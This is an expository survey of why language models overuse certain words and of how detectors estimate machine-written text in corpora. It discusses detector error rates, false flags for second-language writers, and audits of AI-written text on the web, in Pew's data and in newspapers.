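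Nearly all models share some set phrases and overused words, but these vary by genre. *Antislop* (2025) listed the 120 most overused words for each of 67 models, and "flickered" appeared on 98.5% of the lists. "Muttered", "gaze" and "grinned" each appeared on about four fifths. These words are typical of fiction, so a researcher looking for "delve" and "intricate" would miss them.

### Where marker words come from

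After a base model learns to predict text, developers usually train it further in at least two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns from example answers. In preference training, people compare pairs of answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The leading explanation for models' heavy overuse of marker words such as "intricate" is that raters slightly favour answers containing them and training amplifies this preference. Raters may favour these words because, when hurried, they treat them as a sign of quality.

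In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that had risen sharply in biomedical abstracts and that GPT-3.5 overused. They first looked for simpler explanations of the overuse. The words were much rarer in Wikipedia, news and older abstracts than in GPT-3.5's output, so the model was probably not just reproducing the frequencies in its training data. Commentators had suggested that "delve" came from Nigerian English, on the theory that raters used the word themselves, but the 21 words were not clearly more common in any national variety of English. This second test was weak because most of the national samples contained only about a million words.

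Juzek and Ward also measured how predictable human-written and GPT-3.5-written abstracts were to two versions of Llama 2, where a lower score means more predictable. Under the base version, the scores were almost equal, at 1.62 for the human abstracts and 1.63 for the GPT-3.5 abstracts. Under the chat version, they were 1.05 and 0.89. The two versions share the same architecture, which suggests that later training caused the difference. That training included both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, so the comparison can't separate their effects. The scores also reflect all the words in the abstracts, so they don't isolate the effect on particular words.

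They then asked 201 people in India to choose between abstracts with and without the marker words, and found no significant preference overall. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, participants tended to choose the other version, possibly because they already associated the word with ChatGPT.

Their follow-up, *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025), compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of a small Llama 3.2 model on about 9,900 biomedical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words, and the verb "underscore" from 4.3 to 124.9. The tuned version used 814 words significantly more than the base version did, and it used 813 of those significantly more than people did.

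For a second rating experiment, Juzek and Ward recruited 400 people, mostly in Africa, to resemble the workers that technology companies often hire. The participants compared 30 pairs of abstracts of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. After exclusions for inattention and excessive speed, 4,039 ratings remained. Participants chose the version with more overused words 52.4% of the time, which Juzek and Ward report as significant, but they chose it 46.6% of the time in pairs where it contained "nuanced".

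The result is less certain than it appears. The main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each person rated up to 20 pairs. A second analysis allows for this but compares the 52.4% with zero instead of 50%. Its published figures imply a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points, so the preference is about 1.5 standard errors above 50%, which isn't conventionally significant. The experiment also didn't train a model on the ratings, so it can't show that a preference of this size would produce the overuse seen in Llama.

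Later work supports a role for post-training, meaning all training after the base model, more than it supports a role for human ratings in particular. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) gave base and post-trained models the same human-written openings and found that the post-trained models' continuations had less verbatim overlap with human text. But *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse* (2026) found no significant difference between base and tuned versions in four pairs of models. That is a small sample, and the study measured divergence across 24 linguistic features, so the use of individual words could still have changed.

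Researchers can compare the training stages of some open models. In *The One-Word Census*, Parikh (2026) asked models for one-word answers to prompts such as "Name a tree". In one version of the open model OLMo, supervised fine-tuning raised the share of answers that matched the most common answer among 105 models from 23% to 54%, and preference training raised it only to 58%. When asked to pick any word, the base version never chose "serendipity", the most common choice across models. OLMo chose it 14% of the time after fine-tuning, 7% after preference training and 2% after a final round of reinforcement learning. Preference training reduced the use of a favourite word in this test, although choosing a single word is a different task from writing prose.

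Developers often use other models to write example answers, which could also spread wording from one model to another. Milička and colleagues suggest this is why "testament to" appears in models from different companies. Preference training doesn't always aim to match human taste. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes preference pairs that the developers built around differences in capability between the two answers.

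On this evidence, post-training probably introduces most marker words, but whether human raters contribute is unproven. Methods differ between developers and change over time, so marker words can too.

### Applying the ratios to real corpora

People usually ask a model to write an email or a product description, or to improve a draft, and few ask it to continue 500 words of a novel. Studies of editing are therefore closer to ordinary use. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, models increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56% even when asked for minimal edits. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (2025) had three models polish 1,000 Reddit posts and 1,000 scientific papers from before ChatGPT. But the researchers still chose the prompts and kept whatever the models returned.

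Real users may delete a phrase they recognise as typical of AI, ask for another version or rewrite half the text. A controlled comparison doesn't record any of this. The decline of "delve" suggests that such choices can change a word's frequency considerably. The overuse ratio in published text could therefore be much lower than the ratio in raw output, especially for well-known marker words.

Models also change faster than researchers can study them. The newest model in AI Brown is GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released as a preview in February 2025 and began withdrawing within months. Parikh's 2026 study includes the newer GPT-6.1 and Claude Sonnet 5.5. A ratio measured on GPT-4o may be badly wrong for pages written in 2026.

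Old ratios are still useful for old text. A researcher correcting a corpus of pages from 2024 needs to know how the models of 2024 wrote, but may no longer be able to run them. Milička and colleagues missed the chance to sample the original GPT-3, which they believe is probably lost for good. They therefore prioritize sampling models that companies can withdraw, and keep the raw output with the prompts, dates and settings.

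## Tests of detectors and filters

A corpus builder can use a detector to estimate the machine share, α, or to choose texts for removal. Both uses depend on the detector's sensitivity (the fraction of machine-written texts it flags) and its false positive rate (the fraction of human-written texts it flags). Most detectors give each text a score and flag it if the score passes a threshold. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, so one is hard to interpret without the other.

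### Trained classifiers

The most direct method is to train a program on labelled examples. In *EditLens*, Thai, Emi and colleagues (2025) trained one to recognise different amounts of AI editing. They started with human-written reviews, news, stories and educational web pages from before ChatGPT. For each text, they had a model write a counterpart from scratch and also edit the original using one of 303 prompts, such as "Fix any mistakes".

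They then measured how far each edited version had moved from its original. One measure, cosine distance, compares lists of numbers that represent the content of the two texts. They trained a language model to predict this distance from the edited text alone, since a corpus builder rarely has the original draft. The score runs from 0 for human text to 1 for fully generated text. Edits with a distance below 0.03, such as an added comma, count as human, so the detector has a definition of "machine-written" built into it.

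Pangram, which sells detectors and employs three of the four EditLens researchers, released two open versions under the name Open Pangram in 2026. In the company's own test on 2,038 human and 2,046 generated texts, the larger version's error rates for both kinds of text rounded to zero. In another company test, on 7,942 generated texts, the larger version missed 6.2% and the smaller one missed 28.8%.

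Classifiers tend to do worse on models that were not in their training data. Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický (2026), in *Different Time, Different Language*, trained a simple word-based classifier on Czech texts written by people and by GPT-4o. It missed 0.7% of new GPT-4o texts but 26.9% of texts by a Llama model. Corpus builders who filter a growing corpus therefore have to keep retraining the classifier, and its error rates will change each time.

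### Predictability measures

Other detectors need no examples of machine-written text. They use a language model to calculate how predictable each token is, a token being a word or part of a word. The usual measure is log-perplexity, where L is the number of tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1 ÷ L) × sum of log P(token, given the tokens before it)

Models mostly choose probable words, so their text tends to have low log-perplexity. But log-perplexity also depends on the subject. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, asked GPT-4 to write about a capybara that is an astrophysicist. Few texts combine those two words, so its answer had a higher log-perplexity than the average human text.

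Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this with a second model. At each position in the text, the second model predicts the next token, and the first model calculates how improbable those predictions are on average. This average is the cross-perplexity, and the score is a ratio:

Binoculars score = log-perplexity of the text ÷ cross-perplexity

A low score means the text's words were not much less predictable than the ones a model would have chosen in their place. The capybara text scored 0.73, well below the threshold of 0.901, so Binoculars correctly flagged it. Hans and colleagues report that Binoculars caught over 90% of ChatGPT texts in their tests at a false positive rate of 0.01%.

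Human text that a model has memorised is also highly predictable. The US Constitution scored 0.76, and Binoculars flagged three of the 11 famous texts in the study. Such a filter could remove often-quoted laws and speeches from a corpus.

Trained classifiers may depend on predictability too. *Amplifying, Not Learning* (2026) argues that they largely measure how typical a text is, which would explain why they flag some human writing. But Al Ali and colleagues found that detectors for Czech worked well without relying on perplexity. Whether a classifier depends on predictability may vary with the language and the detector.

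### Whole-corpus estimators

A researcher who wants only the machine share doesn't need a verdict on each text. For the mixture method described earlier, Liang and colleagues use only the adjectives in each sentence. From how often each adjective appears in human and in model sentences, they calculate P, the probability of a sentence's particular set of adjectives if a person wrote it, and Q, the probability if a model did. The estimate is the α that maximises:

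sum over all sentences of log[(1 − α) × P + α × Q]

Suppose the estimate uses only one adjective, which appears in 1% of human sentences, 11% of model sentences and 2% of sentences in the new collection. The best estimate of α is then (2 − 1) ÷ (11 − 1), or 10%. Using hundreds of adjectives makes the estimate much more stable.

To validate the method, Liang and colleagues mixed human and generated reviews in known proportions, with the generated share (α) between 0 and 25%. The estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true share for the conference that supplied the training data and within 2.4 points for others. The best per-text detector they compared was off by up to 6.2 and 11.2 points, respectively. When ChatGPT only proofread the reviews, the estimate barely rose, so the method mainly measures substantial rewriting. It also gave estimates of 1.6% to 2.4% for real reviews from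 before ChatGPT, when the true share should have been close to zero.

A corpus builder can't use the method to decide which texts to remove. *Impact of large language models on peer review opinions* (2026) uses the same likelihood to classify individual reviews, but Liang's validation covers only whole collections and doesn't measure the error rate for a single review.

### Watermarks

A developer can make a model's text detectable by adding a watermark. In one common design, the software uses the preceding words to divide the vocabulary into two lists and makes the model slightly favour words from one of them. Anyone who knows the rule can count those words and calculate the false positive rate from theory. But the developer has to cooperate, and short texts contain too few words for a reliable test. In a corpus with text from many models, a missing watermark is no evidence that a person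 wrote the text.

### Error rates by length and language

Published error rates mostly come from English passages of several hundred tokens, while a web corpus also contains comments and product reviews of a few dozen. Janga and Zhan (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, explain why a threshold chosen for long texts can fail on short ones. Many detectors average a score over all tokens, and an average over fewer tokens varies more, so more human texts cross the threshold by chance. If the average human score is the same at every length, then:

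false positive rate at n tokens = 1 − Φ(z × √(n ÷ n₀))

Here n₀ is the length at which the researcher set the threshold, z is the number of standard deviations between the human average and the threshold above it at that length, and Φ(x) is the share of a normal distribution below x. For a false positive rate of 1%, z is 2.33. At a quarter of the original length, the square root is one half, and the false positive rate rises to about 12%.

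Real detectors followed this pattern only in part. When Janga and Zhan set a Binoculars threshold to give 5% false positives at 200 tokens, it flagged 29% of human texts at 10 tokens. For a simpler detector based on log-likelihood, the average human score fell at short lengths, so the false positive rate dropped to 1%. Setting a separate threshold for each length brought the rate back to about 5%, but Binoculars then caught only 22% of machine-written texts at 50 tokens and 59% at 200. Results also varied by genre. At 50 tokens, the same log-likelihood threshold flagged 13.2% of Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of news passages.

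Detection can be even harder in other languages. Ozaman (2026), in *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, tested detectors on Kazakh, using human passages that predate ChatGPT. One public, English-trained detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages but only 52.2% of the machine-written ones, so a flag was evidence of human authorship. After Ozaman reset the thresholds of five such detectors to allow 1% false positives, none caught more than 1.3% of the machine-written passages.

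Binoculars did better, but its results depended on which pair of models it used. With Google's small Gemma models it caught 50.3%, and with a pair of Qwen models it caught 1.3%. Ozaman's own combination of a trained classifier and a predictability measure caught 85.2% of text from models in its training data, at a false positive rate of 0.9%. It caught only 61.3% of text from two models built for Kazakh. These results probably overstate performance somewhat, because Ozaman chose the settings after seeing test results.

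The table puts some of these results beside Pangram's.

| Test | Detector | False positive rate | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, 10 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | Binoculars | 5.9% | 10.5% |
| English, 50 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | Binoculars | 4.9% | 21.6% |
| English, 200 tokens (Janga and Zhan) | Binoculars | 6.8% | 59.1% |
| Kazakh (Ozaman) | Binoculars with Gemma | 0.8% | 50.3% |
| Kazakh (Ozaman) | TMR RoBERTa, a public classifier | 81.4% | 52.2% |
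| English (Pangram) | Binoculars | 12.8% | 89.9% |
| English (Pangram) | Larger Open Pangram model | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The tests used different texts, models and thresholds, so the rows aren't a ranking. In its own test, for instance, Pangram chose thresholds that balanced false positives and false negatives, which partly explains why Binoculars flagged so much human text.

### Edited and mixed text

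In about two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT, users ask it to change a text they supply, according to an OpenAI study that Thai and colleagues cite. Detectors classify such edited text less accurately than fully generated text. In a test with three labels (human, edited and generated), EditLens labeled 90.2% of texts correctly. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flags that are correct, was 94.1 out of 100 for generated text and 86.8 for edited text. Binoculars scored 37.4 for edited text. EditLens's average F1 score across the three labels fell from 90.4 to 85.0 on texts from a model outside its training data.

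The score rises with the amount of editing. In Thai's test of the writing assistant Grammarly, "Fix any mistakes" produced the lowest scores, while requests for a summary or more detail produced the highest. *MixDetect* (2026) estimates editing word by word, and its overall scores correlated at about 0.7 with the number of words actually changed.

Light AI editing can still skew word counts. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) found no consistent pattern in edited text across 14 general features of style, but "notably" was 27 times as frequent in the edited texts as in human ones, and "consequently" 21 times. A detector that uses only such general features could therefore miss edited texts that contain many marker words.

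Some commercial detectors also return a "mixed" verdict, and researchers have to decide how to count it. Epoch AI, a research group, counts only a clear "AI" verdict as a flag in its comparison of three detectors. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) tested two detectors on essays written before ChatGPT and found very low false positive rates for the "AI" verdict. For one detector, GPTZero, the rate rose about tenfold when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted lower confidence. A study that counts mixed verdicts needs a false positive rate measured the same way.

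Most benchmarks label whole documents, so they can't test whether a detector finds one generated paragraph in a human article. *GhostWriter* (Schaaf, Bönisch and Mehler, 2026) presents a German and English dataset that covers several subject areas and models, with some machine-written passages embedded in human texts. The dataset is especially useful for German, which has few of this kind.

### False flags for second-language writers

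In 2023, Liang and other researchers tested seven detectors on 91 English essays by Chinese students and 88 by American eighth-graders. As Al Ali and colleagues recount, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the Chinese students' essays on average, compared with 5.1% of the Americans'. All seven flagged the same 19.8% of the Chinese students' essays. Liang attributed the difference to learners' smaller vocabulary, which makes their writing more predictable.

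Later results are mixed. Hans and colleagues found that Binoculars correctly classified 99.67% of essays from a website for learners of English. Pangram reports that Binoculars flagged 56% of 91 human texts, which appear from their number to be the 2023 set. The larger Open Pangram model flagged 5.5% of them, and the company's commercial detector flagged none. The two Binoculars results come from different essays and thresholds, but a loose threshold can't explain the whole 56%, because at Pangram's threshold Binoculars flagged only 12.8% of the human texts in the company's main test.

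The Czech study found no systematic bias in detectors of three types. Learners' essays were less predictable to a model than native speakers' essays, because grammatical mistakes reduced predictability more than a limited vocabulary increased it. Czech has more word endings to get wrong than English. Genre mattered far more than the writer's first language. The simple word-based classifier flagged 80.2% of thesis abstracts from before ChatGPT, compared with 8.7% of learners' essays and 6.2% of native speakers' essays. The difference between the two groups of essays was not significant.

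In *Style as a Confound*, Park, Jeong and Kim (2026) compared academic manuscripts by second-language writers with professionally edited versions of the same manuscripts. On documents from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Human editing lowered the rate for MAGE, a classifier, from 16.7% to 7.6%, but raised it for Fast-DetectGPT, which measures predictability, from 25.2% to 31.6%. Each pair had the same author and content, so these changes were due to style alone.

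The problem persists in English. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* (2026) cites Stowe and colleagues' 2026 study of sixteen systems, in which learners' essays again received more false flags. It also suggests that part of the difference may come from learners often writing under strict conditions, such as exams. A corpus builder should therefore measure the false positive rate separately for each genre, and for learners' writing if the corpus contains much of it.

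### Correcting the flagged share

The share of texts that a detector flags isn't the machine share, because it includes false positives and omits the machine-written texts that the detector missed:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × false positive rate

Rearranging this gives the correction:

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false positive rate)

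If a detector with a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1% flags 22.4% of a corpus, the true share of machine-generated text is (22.4 − 1) ÷ (90 − 1), or about 24%. The one-adjective estimate of α above uses the same calculation, with the adjective as a very weak detector.

The accuracy of the result depends on the two error rates. If the false positive rate on this corpus were 5%, the true share would be about 20%, and at 10% it would be about 15%. Error rates measured on a benchmark may not hold for other text. In the web audit by Visokay and colleagues, thresholds set for 1% false positives on benchmark text gave higher false positive rates on web pages from before ChatGPT.

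The false positive rate matters most when a corpus contains little machine-written text. If the detector flags 2% of a corpus, the corrected share is 1.1% with a false positive rate of 1% and zero with a rate of 2%.

A weak detector also magnifies errors in the flagged share. In Janga and Zhan's test at 50 tokens, Binoculars' sensitivity exceeded its false positive rate by only 16.7 percentage points, so an error of one point in the flagged share becomes an error of about six points in α. The denominator is negative for the Kazakh detector that flagged human text more often than machine-written text.

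### What a filter leaves behind

Filtering is harder than measuring, because a corpus builder can correct an average for the detector's errors but can't find the individual machine-written texts it missed. Suppose models wrote 24% of the words in a corpus (α = 24%), and the filter has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%. Of every 100 words, the filter leaves 2.4 of the 24 that models wrote and 75.2 of the 76 that people wrote. The machine share falls to 2.4 ÷ 77.6, or about 3%.

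That is a large improvement, but a word with an overuse ratio (r) of 10 still appears about 28% too often. This table applies the same calculation to other filters. The second and third rows use rounded results for Binoculars at 50 and 200 tokens.

| Sensitivity | False positive rate | Machine share left | Inflation factor, r = 10 | Inflation factor, r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 24.0% | 3.16 | 24.76 |
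| 22% | 5% | 20.6% | 2.85 | 21.4 |
| 59% | 5% | 12.0% | 2.08 | 12.9 |
| 90% | 1% | 3.1% | 1.28 | 4.1 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.3% | 1.03 | 1.3 |

The filter doesn't fully remove false trends either. When α rises from 2% to 24%, the word with r = 10 falsely appears to grow by 168%. With 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate, the filter cuts this growth to about 25%, which a linguist could still easily mistake for a real change.

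These figures rest on the assumption that marker words are as common in the machine-written text left in the corpus as in the text the filter removed. If the detector responds to those words, the remaining text will contain fewer of them and the inflation will be smaller. If it mostly misses edited text, words such as "notably" may stay just as inflated. To find out which happens, a corpus builder would have to run the filter on known model output and recalculate r from the texts that pass.

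### Human writing that filters remove

False positives cause the opposite bias. Detectors flag human writing that resembles a model's, so filters remove some words and some groups' writing more than others. Removing a random 1% of human text would do almost no harm, since word frequencies would stay nearly the same.

If a filter wrongly removes 1% of all human text but 20% of the human text that contains "delve", the word's measured frequency in human text will fall by about 19%. If people are adopting the word from models, the filter will remove some of the best evidence of it. The filter may also remove more human text each year as human writing comes to resemble model writing, so a word that is spreading could appear stable.

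Detectors can also mistake specialist writing for machine-generated text, for similar reasons. *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) found that human text full of technical medical terms had statistical patterns like those of machine-written text. The Czech thesis abstracts are a more extreme case, since filtering with that classifier would have removed four fifths of them. Removing so much academic prose would distort the frequencies of academic words, whether or not models overuse them.

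A builder can measure this bias by running the filter on texts from before ChatGPT and comparing word frequencies before and after filtering. Nearly everything the filter removes from those texts is a false positive, so any shift in the frequencies is an effect of the filter. This check can't measure how the filter treats writers who have changed their style since 2022.

### Rules on source, date and provenance

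A corpus builder can select texts using information about their origin rather than judging their wording. This doesn't penalise people for writing like a model, but it can make the corpus narrower.

The strictest rule is to accept only texts that existed before ChatGPT's release. Ozaman did this with dated copies of web pages and an old Wikipedia archive. The rule excludes text from ChatGPT and its successors, but not older machine translation or damaged pages. In a final check of 52 human passages, Ozaman judged only 33 valid. Twelve were broken or cut off, five read like machine translations, and two were boilerplate or partly in Russian. A corpus built this way also can't be used to study language since 2022.

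Corpus builders can record the authorship of newer text as it is written. For *A Multi-Dialectal, Longitudinal Corpus of Human-AI Hybrid Language Production* (2026), Gan, Dunn and colleagues recruited 693 speakers of five national varieties of English. Over four weeks, they wrote on their own and with several kinds of model assistance, such as style suggestions or short continuations. Researchers can therefore compare each person's assisted and unassisted writing without a detector. Assistance increased the variety of vocabulary in this corpus, whereas most studies of fully generated text report less variety. But recruiting writers is slow and expensive, and such a corpus can't approach the billions of words that lexicographers need to study rare words.

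Choosing sources takes fewer resources and works on a larger scale. If 5.8% of .gov pages contain AI text, as Visokay and colleagues estimate, and the same share of words is machine-generated, a corpus of only .gov pages would inflate the frequency of a word with r = 10 by 52%. This is more than the 28% inflation left by the filter in the main example. Applying that filter to the .gov pages would reduce the machine share to about 0.6% and the inflation to about 6%. The resulting corpus would be a fairly clean record of government writing, but a poor guide to how most people write.

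## Audits of how much published text is machine-written

Values for the machine share, α, usually come from audits, in which a team runs detectors over a large sample of published text. Recent estimates range from about 1% for parts of Wikipedia to about 50% for new web articles. They differ mainly because the audits counted different things, so corpus builders should look for the audit whose texts most resemble their own.

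### A sample of the whole crawlable web

In the largest of these audits, Visokay and colleagues estimate that 23.6% of web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. They used Common Crawl, a public archive that takes a snapshot of the web about once a month. They drew 5.1 million pages in all languages, from about 506,000 sites, using 71 snapshots starting in January 2019.

A simple random sample would have included few pages from the web's best-known sites. The team therefore ranked the sites in each snapshot by PageRank, which scores a site by the number and importance of the sites that link to it. They divided the ranking into six tiers, took all of the roughly 900 sites in the top tier and sampled from the rest. Then they weighted the results by the number of pages of each type in the snapshot, so that the final figure represents the whole snapshot.

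A program extracted each page's main text, leaving out menus and similar material, and the team kept only pages with at least 500 characters, or about 80 English words. This left 58% of the pages in the archive. The estimates don't cover individual short posts or anything behind a login.

The team ran Open Pangram on every page and Binoculars only on pages containing English. In a benchmark of other languages, Open Pangram caught 36.3% of machine-written texts and Binoculars caught only 15.1%, too few to justify running it on pages without English.

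To measure false positives, the team used the 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. The thresholds gave 1% false positives on benchmark texts, but Open Pangram flagged 4.5% of the old pages written only in English and 28.5% of those that combined English with another language. The false flags clustered on particular sites, so page templates may have triggered them. As a check, the team ran a commercial detector, Pangram 4, on 20,100 of the old pages, and it flagged two, neither among the 1,593 that Open Pangram had flagged.

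Sensitivity was harder to measure because nobody has a labelled sample of machine-written web pages. The team used benchmarks instead and excluded texts that overlapped with a detector's training data. Including those texts would have raised Open Pangram's measured sensitivity to fully generated English text from 72.5% to 89.9% and lowered the estimated machine share by about a fifth.

A Bayesian model then combined the flags with the error rates. It corrects the flagged share much as described earlier, but does so separately for each type of page and treats the error rates as uncertain. For August 2026 it gives a 95% range of 22.9% to 24.4%.

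The true uncertainty is wider because the result depends on the assumption that the detectors' error rates changed only once, after 2021. Assuming they didn't change at all raises the estimate to 27.7% but fits the data much worse.

The estimate also rests almost entirely on Open Pangram. On English benchmarks, Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of machine-written texts, but in the latest snapshots it flagged only 8% to 13% of the pages that Open Pangram flagged. Either Binoculars works much worse on ordinary web pages than on benchmarks, or many of Open Pangram's flags are wrong. The fitted model implies the first explanation, but the two detectors' results alone can't rule out the second.

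With those caveats, the audit found that the share of pages with machine-written text has been growing faster. It rose by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year from then until August 2026.

### Which sites have the most machine-written text

In August 2026, the machine-written share was 11.6% in the top PageRank tier, which includes WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union's site. It was 27.5% in the lowest tier, which holds 90% of sites, many of them small businesses and personal pages. The difference barely changed when Visokay and colleagues gave every tier the same mix of languages, page lengths and domain endings such as .com.

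Among pages whose language was known, English-only pages had the highest machine-written share, at 32.8%, compared with 20.2% for pages combining English with another language and 17.0% for pages with no English. In February 2023, the English-only share was only 0.6 percentage points higher than the non-English share. The size of the current gap is uncertain because other reasonable versions of the model give a non-English share between 13.3% and 18.4%. More than half of the non-English pages were in languages for which the team had no test data, so 17.0% is not a reliable estimate for any particular language.

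Domain endings matter even more. The table shows the results alongside those of a second audit, by the US-based Pew Research Center.

| Domain ending | Visokay and colleagues, all languages, August 2026 | Pew Research Center, English, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| .com | 29.5% | 9.4% |
| .org | 14.6% | 4.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% | 1.0% |
| .gov | 5.8% | 0.8% |

Both audits found far less machine-written text on government and university sites than on commercial ones. Pew's .gov figure is imprecise because only about five of 669 pages were flagged.

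### Why Pew's figure for English is 10%

The levels in the two columns differ widely. For the Pew audit, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 English pages from each of 49 Common Crawl snapshots. They found significant signs of AI authorship on 10% of the pages from July 2026. Visokay's team used the same archive and detector and got 32.8% for English-only pages a month later.

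Much of the gap comes from which pages each audit counts. The Pew Research Center's methodology sets no minimum length, so the 10% is a share of all English pages, including those with little text besides a menu. Visokay's 32.8% is a share of only the pages with enough text to be eligible. If 58% of English pages are eligible and none of the others contain machine-written text, Visokay's share of all English pages would be about 19%.

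In a similar comparison, Visokay and colleagues calculate that their detector would flag roughly 13% to 19% of all English pages if they skipped the text extraction. They write that this range "brackets" Pew's figure of 10%, but 10% lies below it, so something else must explain the remaining difference.

One possible explanation for the difference is that Pew gave the detector all the text on the page, so the menus and notices around a generated article may have lowered its score. Pew's test was also stricter in practice. It flagged about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT, compared with 4.5% of English-only pages in the other audit, so it probably missed more machine-written pages. Pew reported the flagged share without correcting it for missed pages.

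These differences are large enough that they could explain the gap between the two results. If 19% of all English pages contain machine-written text, a test with a sensitivity of 48% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 9.9% of them. Nobody has measured the sensitivity of Pew's test on whole web pages, so 48% is only the value that would make the two results agree. It is plausible because Open Pangram detected only 72.5% of fully generated benchmark texts, even with a looser threshold and cleaner input.

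Pew compared its detector with a commercial one, Pangram 3.3, on 62,370 pages. The two gave similar totals, but Pew had chosen its threshold to make them similar. They agreed on 96% of pages, mostly because both left the great majority unflagged. Pew reports a kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, of 0.61. Together, the agreement rate and kappa imply that when one detector flagged a page, the other also flagged it only about six times in ten.

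The 32.8% figure is the better starting point for a web corpus, because corpus builders also extract the main text and discard pages with too little of it. Pew's 10% is closer to the share of all English pages on which a detector can find clear signs of AI.

### New pages and articles

Many pages in a web snapshot are older than ChatGPT. Pew flagged 35% of the pages in the July 2026 snapshot that had a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10% to 15% of pages carry a date in their code, and those pages aren't a random sample, so the figure may not hold for undated pages.

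Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found a similar share using pages saved by the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine. They treated a page as new when the archive first saved it. They ran the longest paragraph of each English page, if it had at least 100 words, through Pangram's commercial detector. By mid-2025, the detector classified roughly 35% of new sites as AI-generated or AI-assisted. The match with Pew is partly a coincidence, because Pew's pages date from any time after November 2022 and its test probably missed more AI text.

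Dolezal's audit also suggests that machine-written pages affect more of a corpus than the frequency of a few marker words. The average score for positive sentiment was 0.70 on pages with AI text and 0.34 on the others, and pages with AI text were more similar to each other in meaning. Some of this may come from subject matter, since advertising is positive whether a person or a machine writes it. Dolezal and colleagues didn't find that style was significantly more uniform in months with more AI text. However, they had only 33 monthly samples and measured style by overlapping three-character sequences, so they could easily have missed a real change.

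The highest figure comes from Graphite's *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*. Graphite is a marketing agency that advises companies on attracting visitors from search engines and chatbots, so it has a commercial interest in the subject. It selected 55,400 English articles, dated between January 2020 and March 2026, from Common Crawl. AI had generated most of the text in 35.9% of new articles within a year of ChatGPT's release and in 48% within two years. The share has since stayed near 50% and was 49.9% in the first quarter of 2026.

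Graphite included only pages whose code labels them as articles. These labels help search engines interpret a page, so publishers who add them may care more than most about search traffic, and so have more reason to publish cheap generated articles. The figure therefore shouldn't be applied to all new pages.

Detector errors are less of a problem in Graphite's audit, which averaged the results of detectors from three companies, Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero. Each wrongly flagged less than 2% of articles from before ChatGPT and missed less than 2% of newly generated ones on average. Correcting for errors of that size would barely change a figure of 50%. But the generated test articles were entirely machine-written, so the miss rate could be much higher for articles that a person had reworked. All three detectors showed a similar rise, so the rise in Visokay's audit is unlikely to come only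 from errors by Open Pangram.

Graphite's plateau is compatible with the faster growth across the whole web. The machine-written share of all pages can keep rising while the share among new pages stays the same, because new pages replace older ones that people wrote. Suppose that 17% of all pages contain machine-written text, that a quarter of pages are replaced in a year, and that half of the replacements contain such text. The total would rise by about 8 points, close to the growth that Visokay and colleagues found.

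Graphite suspects that the plateau occurred because publishers learned that generated articles do badly in search, and it reports that few of them appear in Google or ChatGPT. In *RAG Collapse* (2026), however, a detector classified 38.9% of the pages ChatGPT cited in answers to a set of test questions as AI-generated in January 2026, and 42.7% in June. The results depend heavily on the questions, so neither study establishes how much machine-written text people encounter when they search.

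### Marker words and punctuation in Pew's sample

Bestvater and colleagues also counted features typical of AI writing, using only pages dated after ChatGPT's release. The table gives uses per 10,000 words.

| Feature | First half of 2023 | Second half of 2023 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Em dashes | 5.8 | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Oxford commas | 34.0 | 42.6 | 55.5 |
| 27 marker words and phrases | 11.9 | 21.4 | 26.0 |
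| "It's not just X, it's Y" | 0.9 | 1.9 | 2.4 |

Pew compares the latest figures with the first half of 2023 and finds that marker words have more than doubled and the "not just X" pattern has nearly tripled. The starting point matters a great deal, because two thirds of the increase in marker words came between the first and second halves of 2023, and they have risen by only 21% since then. The early jump could be real, since AI articles spread quickly that year in Graphite's data. But the first period includes only dated pages from the first few months after ChatGPT's release, so the sample was probably small.

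The rise in em dashes is more convincing. Their frequency changed little until late 2024 and then more than doubled, to 11.2 per 10,000 words. That timing fits the earlier evidence that the first ChatGPT models used few dashes and later models used more.

Marker words fell from 28.2 to 26.0 per 10,000 words between the second half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, while the share of .com pages that Pew flagged rose from 6.6% to 9.4%. Here too, a fall in marker words didn't mean that people were using AI less. The list also includes words such as "key", "significant" and "essential", which are common in human writing and may account for much of the total. The combined count is therefore a poor guide to the frequency of a rarer word like "delve".

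### Newspapers and Wikipedia

The audits find less machine-written text in newspapers, where editors check most articles before publication, than in new web articles generally. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, ran Pangram on 186,507 articles published online by 1,528 newspapers between June and September 2025. Pangram classified 5.2% as AI-generated and 3.9% as mixed, or 9.1% in total.

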